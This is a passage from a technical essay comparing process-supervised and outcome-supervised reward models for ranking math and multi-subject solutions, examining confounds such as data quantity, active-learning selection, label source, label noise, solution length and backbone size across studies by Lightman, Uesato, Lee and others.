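The researchers first trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. From these they built training sets of different sizes. In each set, 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. The large PRM labelled the steps. The researchers then trained a new small PRM on each set, measured its best-of-500 accuracy, and compared the results with those of PRMs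 trained on random solutions.

To estimate the benefit, Lightman and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of labelled solutions per problem on a logarithmic scale, and compared the slopes of the best-fitting lines with and without selection. They concluded that selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient, so 20 selected solutions per problem would be worth about 52 random ones. A single factor like this applies at every data size only if the two lines are parallel. In that case, if $s$ is the gain in accuracy per doubling of the data and $n$ is the number of solutions,

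$$A_{\text{selected}}(n) = A_{\text{random}}(2.6\,n) = A_{\text{random}}(n) + s\log_2 2.6 \approx A_{\text{random}}(n) + 1.4\,s$$

Selection then improves results as much as about 1.4 doublings of the data. If each doubling added 3 points, selection would add about 4. If the slopes differ, the proportion of data that selection saves rises or falls as the amount of data grows. In his talk, Lightman described the selected data as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

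It is unclear how well the estimate transfers to PRM800K. In the small test, Lightman and colleagues selected solutions only once, whereas they collected the human data over ten rounds, retraining the PRM each time. When they tried retraining in the small test, the process became unstable and the final models were no better. The model trained on the largest set also did slightly worse than the trend predicted. They suspect that selecting 200 of only 1,000 candidates left too little diversity. The factor of 2.6 also covers only the number of labels and leaves out the computation needed to generate and score 1,000 solutions, even when only 20 were chosen.

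A later experiment with a different selection rule gave a similar saving in labels, a factor of about 2. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, a PRM with several output heads scores each solution, and a stronger model labels the solution only if the heads disagree or their average is close to undecided on any step up to the first predicted mistake. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this PRM matched the ProcessBench score of one trained on the whole pool while using half the labels. At half the labels, it scored 3.3 points higher than a PRM trained on random solutions. The researchers chose the thresholds for "undecided" and "disagree" by their results on ProcessBench, which may slightly inflate the method's score, though most of the other thresholds they tried also beat random selection. The saving might also differ for best-of-N.

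### Why the ORM did not train on PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues decided against equalizing the arms by also training the ORM on the PRM800K solutions, using only their final answers, because most of those answers are wrong. Only 14.2% of the solutions, about 10,700, reach the right answer. That is fewer than one per problem on average, so for many problems an ORM would never see a right answer alongside a wrong one.

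The imbalance alone might do limited harm. An ORM that learns most solutions are wrong will give lower scores overall, but best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Selecting convincing wrong answers is a bigger problem because it can reverse what the ORM learns. In an invented example, half of a generator's solutions are right, and 80% of the right ones but 20% of the wrong ones are tidily written. The selected sample below has 86 wrong solutions, all tidy because the PRM overrates tidy solutions, and 14 ordinary right ones.

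| | 100 random solutions | 100 selected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 40 right, 10 wrong | 11 right, 86 wrong |
| Untidy | 10 right, 40 wrong | 3 right, 0 wrong |
| Share of tidy solutions that are right | 80% | 11% |

In the random sample, tidy solutions are more likely to be correct. An ORM trained on the selected sample would learn to associate tidiness with wrong answers, and would then tend to rank the generator's ordinary solutions in the wrong order. The same sample would mislead a PRM much less, because each tidy wrong solution provides a run of steps labelled correct and then one labelled incorrect, so tidy writing still goes with mostly correct labels.

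Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence on the milder issue of imbalance. Balancing right and wrong solutions within each problem raised the average accuracy of their cross-entropy implicit PRM from 48.4% to 49.0%, while randomly discarding solutions until the whole dataset was balanced lowered it to 47.8%. Both effects are small, but they suggest that an answer-labelled model benefits less from an even overall split than from contrasts between right and wrong solutions to the same problem, of which PRM800K has few.

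Lightman and colleagues also trained the ORM on a mixture of PRM800K and random solutions, but it did no better than the ORM trained on random solutions alone. This is weak evidence that a shortage of convincing wrong answers wasn't holding the ORM back. If the mixture included all 1.2 million random solutions, only about 6% of it came from PRM800K. The convincing wrong solutions in PRM800K were also ones that a PRM had scored highly, and an ORM might score different ones highly. A fairer test would use active learning for the ORM, training it on the wrong solutions that it scores highest. This would need no human labels, because the answer key already marks those solutions as wrong.

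### The net effect of the two differences

With 1.2 million solutions against 75,000, the ORM had 16 times as many, or four doublings. Let $s_O$ be the ORM's gain per doubling and $s_P$ the PRM's, both in percentage points. With equal numbers of random solutions, the PRM's lead would have been roughly

$$5.8 + 4\,s_O - 1.4\,s_P$$

The middle term is what the ORM would lose with only 75,000 solutions, and the last is what the PRM would lose without selection. If the ORM gains half a point per doubling and the PRM gains one point, the corrected lead is 6.4 points, slightly more than the measured one. Even if the extra solutions did not improve the ORM, the PRM would have to gain more than 4.2 points per doubling for selection to explain its whole lead. At that rate, cutting PRM800K to a tenth of its size would have lowered the PRM's score by about 14 points, putting it below majority voting.

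The least certain number in this calculation is the 1.4. If ten rounds of selection at full scale were worth a factor of 10 instead of 2.6, a gain of 1.8 points per doubling would be enough to explain the lead. The benefit may be larger in this comparison because a search over 1,860 solutions is very likely to find a convincing wrong one, and PRM800K consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions. The test of selection used best-of-500, which would capture some of this effect but perhaps not all.

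Counting labels instead of solutions makes the ORM's advantage in quantity much smaller, since 1.2 million answer labels are only 1.5 times as many as 800,000 step labels. The difference in quantity probably hid some of the advantage of process supervision, and selection probably exaggerated it. Neither seems large enough to account for all 5.8 points. Lightman and colleagues reached a similar view more directly, through a small-scale experiment in which the PRM still outperformed the ORM when both trained on identical solutions.

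### Does the amount of data explain the DeepMind result?

Lightman and colleagues also use the amount of supervision to explain why Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues' labellers read 75,000 solutions, 48 times as many as the 1,560 read by Uesato and colleagues' labellers. In the small-scale experiment, a PRM trained on few solutions did about as well as an ORM trained on many, and the PRM did better than the ORM when it was trained on more solutions. On this account, Uesato and colleagues compared a little step-level supervision with a lot of final-answer supervision, so the small-scale results would lead us to expect the near tie they found.

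The main support for this explanation is that the curves come from a controlled experiment. They also show the PRM leading in models pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4, so its advantage does not seem to require a model as strong as OpenAI's.

However, the curves describe PRMs that learn only from step labels, whereas DeepMind's PRM started as a fully trained ORM. Lightman and colleagues summarize the DeepMind result as process supervision matching outcome supervision with less data, but they don't count the ORM's training data, which the PRM also had. Perhaps 1,560 solutions were too few to improve a good ORM much and 75,000 would have been enough, but the OpenAI curves don't test this revised explanation.

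*Math-Shepherd* offers a rough check, because Wang and colleagues trained on about 170,000 step-labelled GSM8K solutions, more than 100 times DeepMind's number. Their PRM beat their ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 for DeepMind, so far more step-level data did not produce a large absolute gap on these problems. But their ORM also left fewer errors to remove than DeepMind's did. Their PRM eliminated between 9% and 17% of those errors, compared with about 5% for DeepMind's, which fits a modest effect of scale. Their step labels were also generated automatically, and noise in them may have reduced the PRM's lead.

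Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller on GSM8K because its solutions are shorter, but results from Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI only partly support this. When they divided the MATH problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them, the PRM led in every fifth, including the easiest. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, because a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that the ORM scored too highly. Easy MATH problems differ from GSM8K's grade-school problems, but difficulty for the generator doesn't seem to create the gap.

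The strongest evidence against data scale as a full explanation comes from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), in which PRMs performed about as well as ORMs on MATH itself, with a slight lead on the hard problems. The researchers trained the PRMs on PRM800K's human labels and the ORMs on 32 sampled solutions per problem, keeping the ratio of right to wrong answers for each problem between 1:3 and 3:1. Both were trained only on problems from the three easier levels of MATH and tested on all five. Even if only a quarter of PRM800K comes from those three levels, these PRMs had 12 times as many human-labelled solutions as DeepMind's PRMs.

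This comparison is also confounded, probably in the ORM's favour, because the ORMs trained on solutions from the kind of model whose work they later ranked, while the PRMs trained on solutions by GPT-4. Models trained on both sets of data clearly outperformed models trained on only one, perhaps because models learn different things from step labels and answer labels, or because the combined set was bigger. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* also reports that ORMs on MATH agree more with step labels than with the answer labels they trained on, as Uesato and colleagues had found on GSM8K. Near ties are therefore less surprising, since a good ORM may already have learned much of what it would learn from step labels.

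Several other differences between the DeepMind and OpenAI studies could also have contributed to their conflicting results:

| | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K | MATH |
| Pretrained model | 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model | GPT-4 with extra mathematical training |
| Starting point of the PRM | the trained ORM | the pretrained model |
| Solutions that people labelled | three per problem, where majority voting had failed | mostly convincing wrong answers |
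| Help for the labellers | a full reference solution | the final answer only |
| Steps after the first mistake | labelled incorrect | not labelled |
| Choosing an answer at test time | votes weighted by score, 96 samples | highest score, 1,860 samples |

The number of samples could matter on its own, because the PRM's lead in the OpenAI study widened as the number grew. A direct test of the data-scale explanation would hold all these factors fixed and vary only the number of step labels. Since PRM800K is public, researchers could take a finished ORM for MATH and train copies of it further on 1,560, 15,000 and 75,000 of its solutions. If the explanation is right, the copy trained on 1,560 solutions should roughly tie with the original ORM, and the copy trained on 75,000 should clearly beat it.

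## Comparisons that use the same solutions for both kinds of label

Researchers can rule out differences in the number and choice of training solutions by labelling one set of solutions twice. One reward model trains on step labels and the other on a single label per solution, so any gap between the models must come from the labels or from how each model uses them. *Math-Shepherd* used this design, as did a small-scale experiment by Lightman and colleagues and a more recent set of experiments by Lee and colleagues, which took their labels from other sources.

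The source of the labels can be a confound. An answer key can be used to grade a finished solution but not a single step, so step labels have to come from a person or a model. A good labeller may improve a reward model whether the labels are for steps or final answers. In the invented example below, step labels add 3 points with either labeller.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy with one label per solution | Accuracy with step labels |
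|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 60% | not available |
| Strong model | 63% | 66% |
| Weak model | 58% | 61% |

A study that compares the strong model's step labels with the answer key reports a gap of 6 points, double the process advantage of 3 points. With the weak model's step labels, the gap is 1 point. To measure the process advantage, a study needs step labels and final-answer labels from the same source.

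### A large model labels solutions for small ones

Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on as many as 200 solutions per problem, which comes to 2.4 million solutions if they used the same 12,000 problems as PRM800K. As in their test of active learning, the large PRM replaced human labellers. The experiment went as follows:

1. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem, which gave datasets of several sizes.
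2. The large PRM estimated the probability that each step was bad. The researchers counted a step as incorrect if this probability was above 20%. They set the threshold that low because the large PRM tended to rate steps slightly too favourably.
3. They labelled every dataset in three ways: with the large PRM's step labels up to the first incorrect step, with one label per solution from the large PRM, and with a check of the final answer. The large PRM's label for a whole solution was "correct" only if every step passed the threshold.
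4. They trained small reward models on each version, using three random seeds.
5. Each reward model ranked 500 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers graded the final answer of the top one.

Suppose the large PRM gives the four steps of a solution probabilities of 3%, 5%, 25% and 60% of being bad. The first two steps are then labeled correct, the third is labeled incorrect, and the fourth gets no label. The solution as a whole is labeled incorrect. With a threshold of 50%, the first mistake would have been at the fourth step instead.

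The garden solution, which confuses area with perimeter and still reaches 18, shows how the three forms of supervision differ. If the large PRM detects the mistake, the labels are:

| Form of supervision | Labels for the garden solution |
|---|---|
| Step labels from the large PRM | step 1 correct, step 2 incorrect, step 3 unlabelled |
| Whole-solution label from the large PRM | incorrect |
| Final-answer check | correct |

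Step labels produced the best reward models at every dataset size, followed by whole-solution labels from the large PRM, which were noticeably better than final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues published these results as graphs, without a table of values. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a study of ways to improve models after training, puts outcome supervision at about 52% and step labels about 8 points higher, but doesn't specify which of the two kinds of outcome label it means. That lead would be larger than the 5.8 points at full scale, but it would eliminate a slightly smaller share of outcome supervision's errors (17% against 21%).

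### What each pair of arms isolates

The two arms that use the large PRM's labels differ only in whether the labels give the location of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling steps there partly to keep the comparison simple. The gap between these arms is the study's best estimate of the advantage of process supervision when both kinds of label come from the same labeller.

The gap between whole-solution labels and final-answer checks comes from the solutions on which the large PRM and the answer key disagree. Lightman and colleagues attribute it to false positives, which pass the answer check but which the large PRM can reject. But the large PRM can also reject sound solutions and accept ones with wrong answers. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 solutions have the right answer, and that 40 of those rest on bad reasoning. If the large PRM rejects 30 of the 40, but also rejects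 20 sound solutions and accepts 60 with wrong answers, the two sets of labels differ on 110 solutions, and only 30 of those differences are corrected false positives.

The better results from the large PRM's labels are somewhat surprising, because best-of-500 is graded by final answers, which the answer key labels almost perfectly. One plausible reason is harm from false positives. Another is that a small model may find the large PRM's labels easier to learn, since they depend only on the solution's text, whereas the key's labels also depend on the correct answer, which the small model would have to work out. Uesato and colleagues suspected something similar of their ORM. A fourth arm could distinguish these explanations by using the answer key for everything except the right-answer solutions that the large PRM rejects.

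Lightman and colleagues regard the large PRM's whole-solution labels as the more relevant baseline, since false positives may be less of a problem in other fields than in MATH, but they leave the choice to the reader. Both baselines are useful, because without the whole-solution labels from the PRM, we could not tell how much of the total gap came from changing the labeller.

### How far the labeller explains the gap

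The large PRM learned from human step labels, and it labels a whole solution by summarizing its step labels. A laboratory with only an answer key could not produce such whole-solution labels. They strengthen the whole-solution arm, so the gap between that arm and the step-level arm probably understates what a laboratory would gain by moving from answer checks to step labels of this quality. The gap between step labels and answer checks overstates the advantage of process supervision, because it includes the benefit of copying a much stronger model.

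Training a small model to imitate a larger one, known as distillation, often improves the small model whatever the task. Here the small model learns from several of the large model's judgments per solution in the step-level arm, one in the whole-solution arm and none in the answer-check arm. If OpenAI's large ORM had labelled the same solutions, the answer-based arm would also have had a strong teacher, but one trained without step labels.

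The labeller's mistakes can also affect the ORM and PRM arms unequally. If the large PRM wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it rejects about 18% of sound ten-step solutions. This favours step labels, because the ORM's only label for each rejected solution is wrong, while the PRM being trained still gets correct labels on the steps before the false alarm. The ORM has the advantage if the large PRM misses a mistake at step 4 and flags step 7 instead, because the whole-solution label is still right but the step labels mark the mistake and the two steps built on it as correct.

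*AutoPSV* (2024) nearly reverses the OpenAI set-up by taking its step labels from a verifier trained only on outcomes. This verifier relabelled the training solutions step by step, and a new model then learned from those labels. On GSM8K, the original verifier picked the right answer for 60.7% of problems with one generator and 74.1% with another. The model trained on step labels reached 59.1% and 71.4%. Both beat majority voting, which scored 50.0% and 69.1%.

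This comparison is not well matched, because the step-trained model learned from labels produced by the outcome model it is compared with, and models trained this way often perform slightly worse than the model that supplied their labels. Still, turning the outcome model's knowledge into step labels did not improve accuracy. The automatic labels in *Math-Shepherd* also come from final answers, but each one requires new completions, which provide new evidence about that step, and there the PRM did outperform the ORM.

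### Training passes and prediction targets

Lightman and colleagues describe the choice of supervision as the only difference between the three arms, but their appendices suggest that the number of training passes also differed. They trained ORMs for one pass through the data and report two passes for "all of our PRMs", which would include the small ones. They chose two because the second pass helped PRMs on small datasets, though it helped less on large ones.

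This difference could favour the PRM, mostly where there were few solutions per problem, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A second pass over the same solutions should help the ORM no more than training on an equal number of new ones, which would double the data. If the ORM gained 2 points per doubling, a second pass would cut an 8-point gap to no less than 6. The ORM might not gain at all, since the one that Zihan Wang and colleagues trained on MATH got worse after a fifth of a pass.

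The ORM and PRM also learn differently from their labels. Because the ORM's target is the same at every token, it learns to give low scores even to the sound early steps of a wrong solution. The ORM has far more prediction targets than the PRM, but they carry less information. Most of this difference is part of the treatment rather than a confound, because only step labels can show that the early steps were sound.

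### Human labels in both arms

The mathematics experiment by Lee and colleagues avoids several of these problems. They trained an ORM and a PRM on PRM800K, starting from the same backbones, Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. Both reward models were classifiers, which output a score without generating text, and both were trained for one pass through the data with the same settings. The PRM used the human step labels. The ORM's label was "correct" only if people had marked every step correct, so false positives did not count as correct. In effect, this repeats OpenAI's comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels, with people providing the labels.

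When choosing among 16 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the PRM again picked correct answers more often than the ORM on both GSM8K and MATH. The ORM with the smaller backbone did worse than majority voting. Lee and colleagues also tested whether each model could judge if the final answers in ProcessBench were correct. The PRM did better overall, but with the larger backbone it did slightly worse on the two hardest sets of problems.

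However, the ORM was probably handicapped by the excess of convincing wrong answers in PRM800K, which had kept Lightman and colleagues from training an ORM on that dataset alone. Lee and colleagues describe balancing right and wrong examples for their generative reward models, which write out a check before giving a verdict, but mention no such step for the classifiers. The code that db-Lee published as *Multi-RM* lists training sets only for the other subjects, so it does not show whether the ORM's examples were balanced.

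Of the two generative models, both trained on balanced data, the ORM did slightly better than the PRM in best-of-16. So in mathematics the PRM led only where the ORM's data appear to have been unbalanced. This imbalance may explain the PRM's lead, but the generative models also differ from the classifiers in other ways.

QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, wrote the generative ORM's training checks in response to a prompt that asked for verification "step by step". The outcome labels served only to filter these checks. In a published example from law, the check goes through the solution's claims one at a time before accepting the answer. The ORM therefore learned step-by-step checking from a stronger model, even though nobody had labelled the steps, so its success cannot be credited to final-answer labels alone.

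### Fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues ran their main experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from law to engineering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 84,098 training solutions to 5,750 questions. The ORM classifier was trained on labels from the answer key, and the PRM classifier on step labels from the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was given the correct option and prompted to find the first bad step. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy on 2,063 test questions for the four reward models, all with a 14-billion-parameter backbone.

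| Generator | Majority voting | ORM classifier | PRM classifier | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

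The two classifiers performed about equally, with the PRM scoring between 0.8 points below and 0.5 points above the ORM. The generative ORM did best with every generator, beating the ORM classifier by 2 to 5 points. It also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without further training. On medical and legal questions, both generative models clearly beat the classifiers. However, the generative ORM took over 100 times as long to score a solution.

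The generative PRM was well behind the generative ORM, but at 16 samples it was about level with the classifiers, and it beat both of them with two of the five generators. Lee and colleagues attribute its weakness to a filter that kept only 28% of its training checks, compared with 51% for the generative ORM. When they relaxed the filter, that share rose to 45.5%, but best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still below the ORM's 70.0%. The smaller training set therefore seems to explain little of the gap. The mix of lengths may explain more, because the relaxed filter corrected only about a third of the mismatch with the test solutions.

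Much more than the subject changed between the mathematics experiments and this one.

| | OpenAI, small scale | Lee and colleagues, mathematics | Lee and colleagues, 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of step labels | large PRM | people | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| Source of whole-solution labels | large PRM or answer key | people's step labels | answer key |
| Training solutions | random samples | mostly convincing wrong answers | random samples |
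| Passes, PRM and ORM | two and one | one each | one each |
| Better classifier | PRM | PRM | neither |

The balance of right and wrong answers probably changed too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers about half of the test questions correctly, so its training solutions were presumably far more balanced than PRM800K's. An ORM that suffers from lopsided data would lose in mathematics and catch up across the 14 subjects even if process supervision had the same advantage in both settings. Imbalance can't fully explain the PRM's lead in mathematics, because OpenAI trained its small-scale ORMs on random samples and they still lost. But the possible difference in balance makes the contrast between the two settings weak evidence about the effect of subject matter.

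One additional test suggests that step labels help modestly outside mathematics. Training a separate model for each subject left each with much less data, and both classifiers got much worse, the ORM slightly more so. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ORM lost more because whole-solution labels carry less information. Step labels may then be most useful when solutions are scarce, so a tie on 84,098 solutions would not rule out an advantage for step labels on 5,000.

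### Longer solutions

Lee and colleagues argue that PRMs have a built-in weakness on long solutions. If a PRM multiplies its step scores, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms, and the errors in the terms add up. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the logarithm of the solution's score and $T$ the number of steps. They prove that

$$E[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the error on a step, $k$ is the distance in steps over which errors can be related, and $\rho$ limits how strongly two related errors can cancel. Suppose the error per step has a standard deviation of 0.1 and errors on different steps are independent. The typical error in the sum is then 0.2 for a solution of 4 steps and 0.5 for one of 25, so the score is off by a factor of about 1.2 in the short solution and 1.65 in the long one.

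For ORMs they prove an upper bound that does not depend on length, but they do so by assuming that the variance of the ORM's error has a limit that does not depend on length either. A sceptic would dispute something close to this assumption, because an ORM has to detect a mistake anywhere in the text, and that could well get harder as the text grows.

The theorem for PRMs also fits the experiments loosely. It concerns the product of the step scores, while the main results use the lowest step score, whose errors do not add up in the same way. The theorem also measures error in the score itself, but best-of-N depends only on how solutions to the same problem compare, so an error that lowers all their scores equally does not change which solution is chosen.

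Lightman and colleagues argue in the other direction. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake, so learning that one more is wrong adds little information. If 95% of solutions are wrong, the label "incorrect" carries about 0.07 bits. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first mistake adds 3.3 bits. By this reasoning, step labels should be most valuable on hard problems, where solutions tend to be long.

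The measurements support the length argument mainly for the generative PRM. Across 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues correlated the average number of steps with each model's improvement over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the PRM classifier, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the two ORMs. Only the generative PRM's correlation is significant at the 5% level, which with 14 subjects requires an absolute value above about 0.53.

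Both PRMs became less accurate as solutions got longer when they had to accept or reject single solutions at a cut-off of 0.5. The fixed cut-off may exaggerate this problem for the PRM classifier. The more steps a sound solution has, the more likely one of them is to get a low score. If that score is 0.45, the PRM rejects the solution, but would still rank it first in best-of-N if the other solutions scored 0.3. This could be why the PRM classifier did worse than the ORM at accepting and rejecting solutions but tied with it at ranking them.

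Long solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake and recover. PRMs trained only on steps up to the first mistake get no examples of recovery. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 15% of ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step and a right final answer. PRMs did particularly badly on these, and got worse with a larger backbone. However, the grading counted accepting these solutions as correct, so a PRM was marked wrong for rejecting a lucky answer, like the garden solution, as well as for missing a real recovery. The theory doesn't cover recoveries, because it assumes that a correct last step means the earlier steps are correct too.

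The ORMs did better on these solutions. When Lee and colleagues replaced all the steps except the last with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply, and it dropped more with the larger backbone. Models trained on whole-solution labels evidently use the intermediate steps as well as recognising right answers.

### Noise in the step labels

Lee and colleagues also blame noise in the automatic step labels for the PRMs' weaker results outside mathematics. To test the effect of noise, they randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. The PRM classifier's performance on GSM8K solutions fell sharply as noise increased, while the generative PRM was less affected. In the introduction to the October 2025 version, Lee and colleagues name the ORM classifier as the sensitive model, but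 they correct this to the PRM in the 2026 revision.

Random label flips especially harm a PRM trained only on steps up to the first one marked wrong. If each label in a correct ten-step solution has a 10% chance of flipping, only 35% of such solutions keep all ten labels correct. On average, the PRM trains on 6.5 of the ten steps, because mislabeling a correct step as wrong also removes every later step from training.

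Lee and colleagues recommend ORMs when labels are noisy. That makes sense if the ORM's labels come from an answer key, since noise in step labels can't affect them. The recommendation doesn't follow when the ORM's labels are derived from the step labels, as in their own mathematics experiment, because the same 10% noise would turn 65% of sound ten-step solutions into negative examples. Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. A language model used as a labeller probably repeats the same kind of mistake, and a PRM could learn that pattern.

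A more direct test is to improve the labels and see whether the PRM then beats the ORM by more. Lee and colleagues relabelled the MMLU-Pro steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash, mainly to try to improve the generative PRM, but a parsing problem limited them to replacing about 60% of the labels. With 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the PRM classifier's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the ORM. With two or four solutions, relabelling made the classifier very slightly worse. The gain at 16 is about 21 questions, and changing one training setting had moved the PRM's accuracy by half as much, so this is weak evidence. Still, a gain is what one would expect if the quality of the labeller, rather than the subject, had hidden part of the advantage of process supervision.

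## Different base models and solution generators

Two reward models trained on equal numbers of well-matched labels can still differ in the models they depend on. Each depends on a backbone, a training generator that wrote the solutions it learned from, and a test generator that wrote the solutions it ranks. Both arms of a study usually rank the same solutions, so the test generator seldom differs between them. It still matters because it may resemble one arm's training generator more than the other's.

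In a hypothetical example, step labels raise accuracy by 2 points, a larger backbone raises it by 4, and training on solutions from a different generator than the one used at test time lowers it by 3. The two arms differ only in the factors listed in the table.

| Step-level arm | Final-answer arm | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger backbone | Smaller backbone | 6 points |
| Smaller backbone | Larger backbone | −2 points |
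| Another generator's solutions | Test generator's solutions | −1 point |
| Another generator's solutions | Another generator's solutions | 2 points |

The last comparison is correct only if unfamiliar solutions reduce the performance of both kinds of reward model equally. If they reduced the ORM's performance by 5 points instead of 3, the gap would be 4 points. That would be a real benefit of step labels, but only for people who rank solutions from a new generator.

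### Backbones on a leaderboard

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of scores that is unusually useful for comparing reward models, because some of its entries share a backbone or a training set. The paper reports best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven test sets, with a 7-billion-parameter and a 72-billion-parameter generator from the Qwen2.5-Math family. It also reports results on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution.

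| Reward model's backbone | Training data | Best-of-8, 7B generator | Best-of-8, 72B generator | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | *Math-Shepherd* | 64.2% | 68.1% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | *Math-Shepherd* | 64.3% | 69.5% | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | PRM800K | 64.9% | 69.4% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Qwen team's step labels | 67.6% | 69.9% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | Qwen team's step labels | 69.3% | 70.7% | 78.3 |
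| 72B ORM from an earlier Qwen project | one score per solution | 68.9% | 70.8% | 38.9 |
| Majority voting | none | 66.2% | 70.2% | |

Training a Qwen backbone instead of a Mistral one on the *Math-Shepherd* data made almost no difference with the smaller generator and added 1.4 points with the larger one. On ProcessBench the Qwen version did worse overall, but it scored much higher on grade-school problems (62.5 against 47.9) and much lower on Omni-MATH, a hard set (7.7 against 23.8). The effect of a backbone therefore depends on what the model is ranking and how researchers measure success, so subtracting a fixed number of points from leaderboard scores can't correct for it. This comparison also doesn't fully isolate the backbone, because the Qwen team gave its version a new output layer for scores, whereas *Math-Shepherd* trained its PRMs to predict one of two special tokens.

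The 72B PRM scores 0.4 points higher than the 72B ORM with the smaller generator, and the ORM scores 0.1 points higher with the larger one. Neither gap estimates the advantage of process supervision, because the two models also differ in training data and labeller. Zhang and colleagues trained the PRM on solutions where Monte Carlo labels and a 72B judge agreed on the location of the error, but they used an existing ORM. Which model scores higher also depends on the choice of PRM. The 7B PRM, which came from the same data pipeline as the 72B one, scores 1.3 points lower than the ORM with the smaller generator.

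Isolating the effect of supervision type would require an ORM trained from the same base model and on the same solutions as the PRM, and this leaderboard does not include one. The public ORMs in Yuan and colleagues' results are not matched in this way either.

### How much size matters

PRMs generally improve with backbone size, but with diminishing returns. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained PRMs from seven Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy in mathematics rose quickly with size among the smaller models, then more slowly. A difference in backbone size therefore confounds comparisons most when the models are small. Chen and colleagues trained no ORMs, so their results don't show whether the advantage of PRMs over ORMs also changes with size.

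*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Hanning Zhang, Pengcheng Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, reports numbers for both effects. The team trained PRMs from Llama backbones of three sizes, all on solutions by one Mistral model, and an ORM from the largest backbone. The PRMs use the same labelling rule as *Math-Shepherd*. The table gives best-of-64 accuracy on that Mistral model's solutions to GSM8K and to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

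| Backbone | PRM, GSM8K | PRM, MATH-500 | ORM, GSM8K | ORM, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 83.9% | 35.9% | | |
| 3B | 84.8% | 41.1% | | |
| 8B | 89.1% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

With the same 8B backbone, the PRM leads by about 1 point on each test. Going from 1B to 8B adds 4 to 5 points, so the backbone matters several times as much as the kind of supervision. If the PRM had the 3B backbone and the ORM had the 8B one, the ORM would lead by 3.3 points on GSM8K and the PRM by 1.8 points on MATH-500. The 3B PRM's good result on MATH-500 may be partly due to instruction tuning, which the two smaller backbones had and the 8B one did not.

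In mathematics, PRMs seem to beat ORMs across model sizes. *Math-Shepherd* paired generators of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with reward models of the same size, and the PRM beat the ORM each time. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also reports a PRM lead on MATH-500 at every reward-model size. Outside mathematics, however, it found that the better reward model depended on the backbone. The 9B PRM beat the 9B ORM on programming problems but lost on graduate-level science questions, while the 32B PRM lost on programming and won on science. Because the step labels covered only mathematics, these results are weak evidence about step-level supervision in programming or science, but they show that a study with a single backbone could have reached either conclusion.

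The reward model's size relative to the test generator also matters. *Math-Shepherd* found that small reward models ranking a large generator's solutions did worse than majority voting, while large reward models greatly improved a small generator's results. The Qwen team's results fit this pattern, with its 7B PRM scoring 1.4 points above voting on the 7B generator's solutions and 0.3 points below it on the 72B generator's. If both arms use reward models too weak for the test generator, a near tie is poor evidence that step labels add nothing.

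### One model's mistakes and another's

A reward model learns from the mistakes in its training solutions, but another generator may make different mistakes, which researchers call distribution shift. Suppose that 80% of generator A's wrong solutions contain arithmetic errors and 20% misread the problem, while generator B's shares are reversed. A reward model trained on A's solutions might catch 90% of the arithmetic errors but only 50% of the misreadings, which were rarer in its training data. It would then catch 82% of A's wrong solutions and 58% of B's.

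Solutions from an unfamiliar generator could hurt either the ORM or the PRM more. An ORM learns only from whether a solution's final answer is correct, so it may rely on patterns that accompany correct answers in one generator's solutions but not in another's. Human judgements of whether a step is correct don't depend on which generator wrote it, which should help a PRM trained on human labels.

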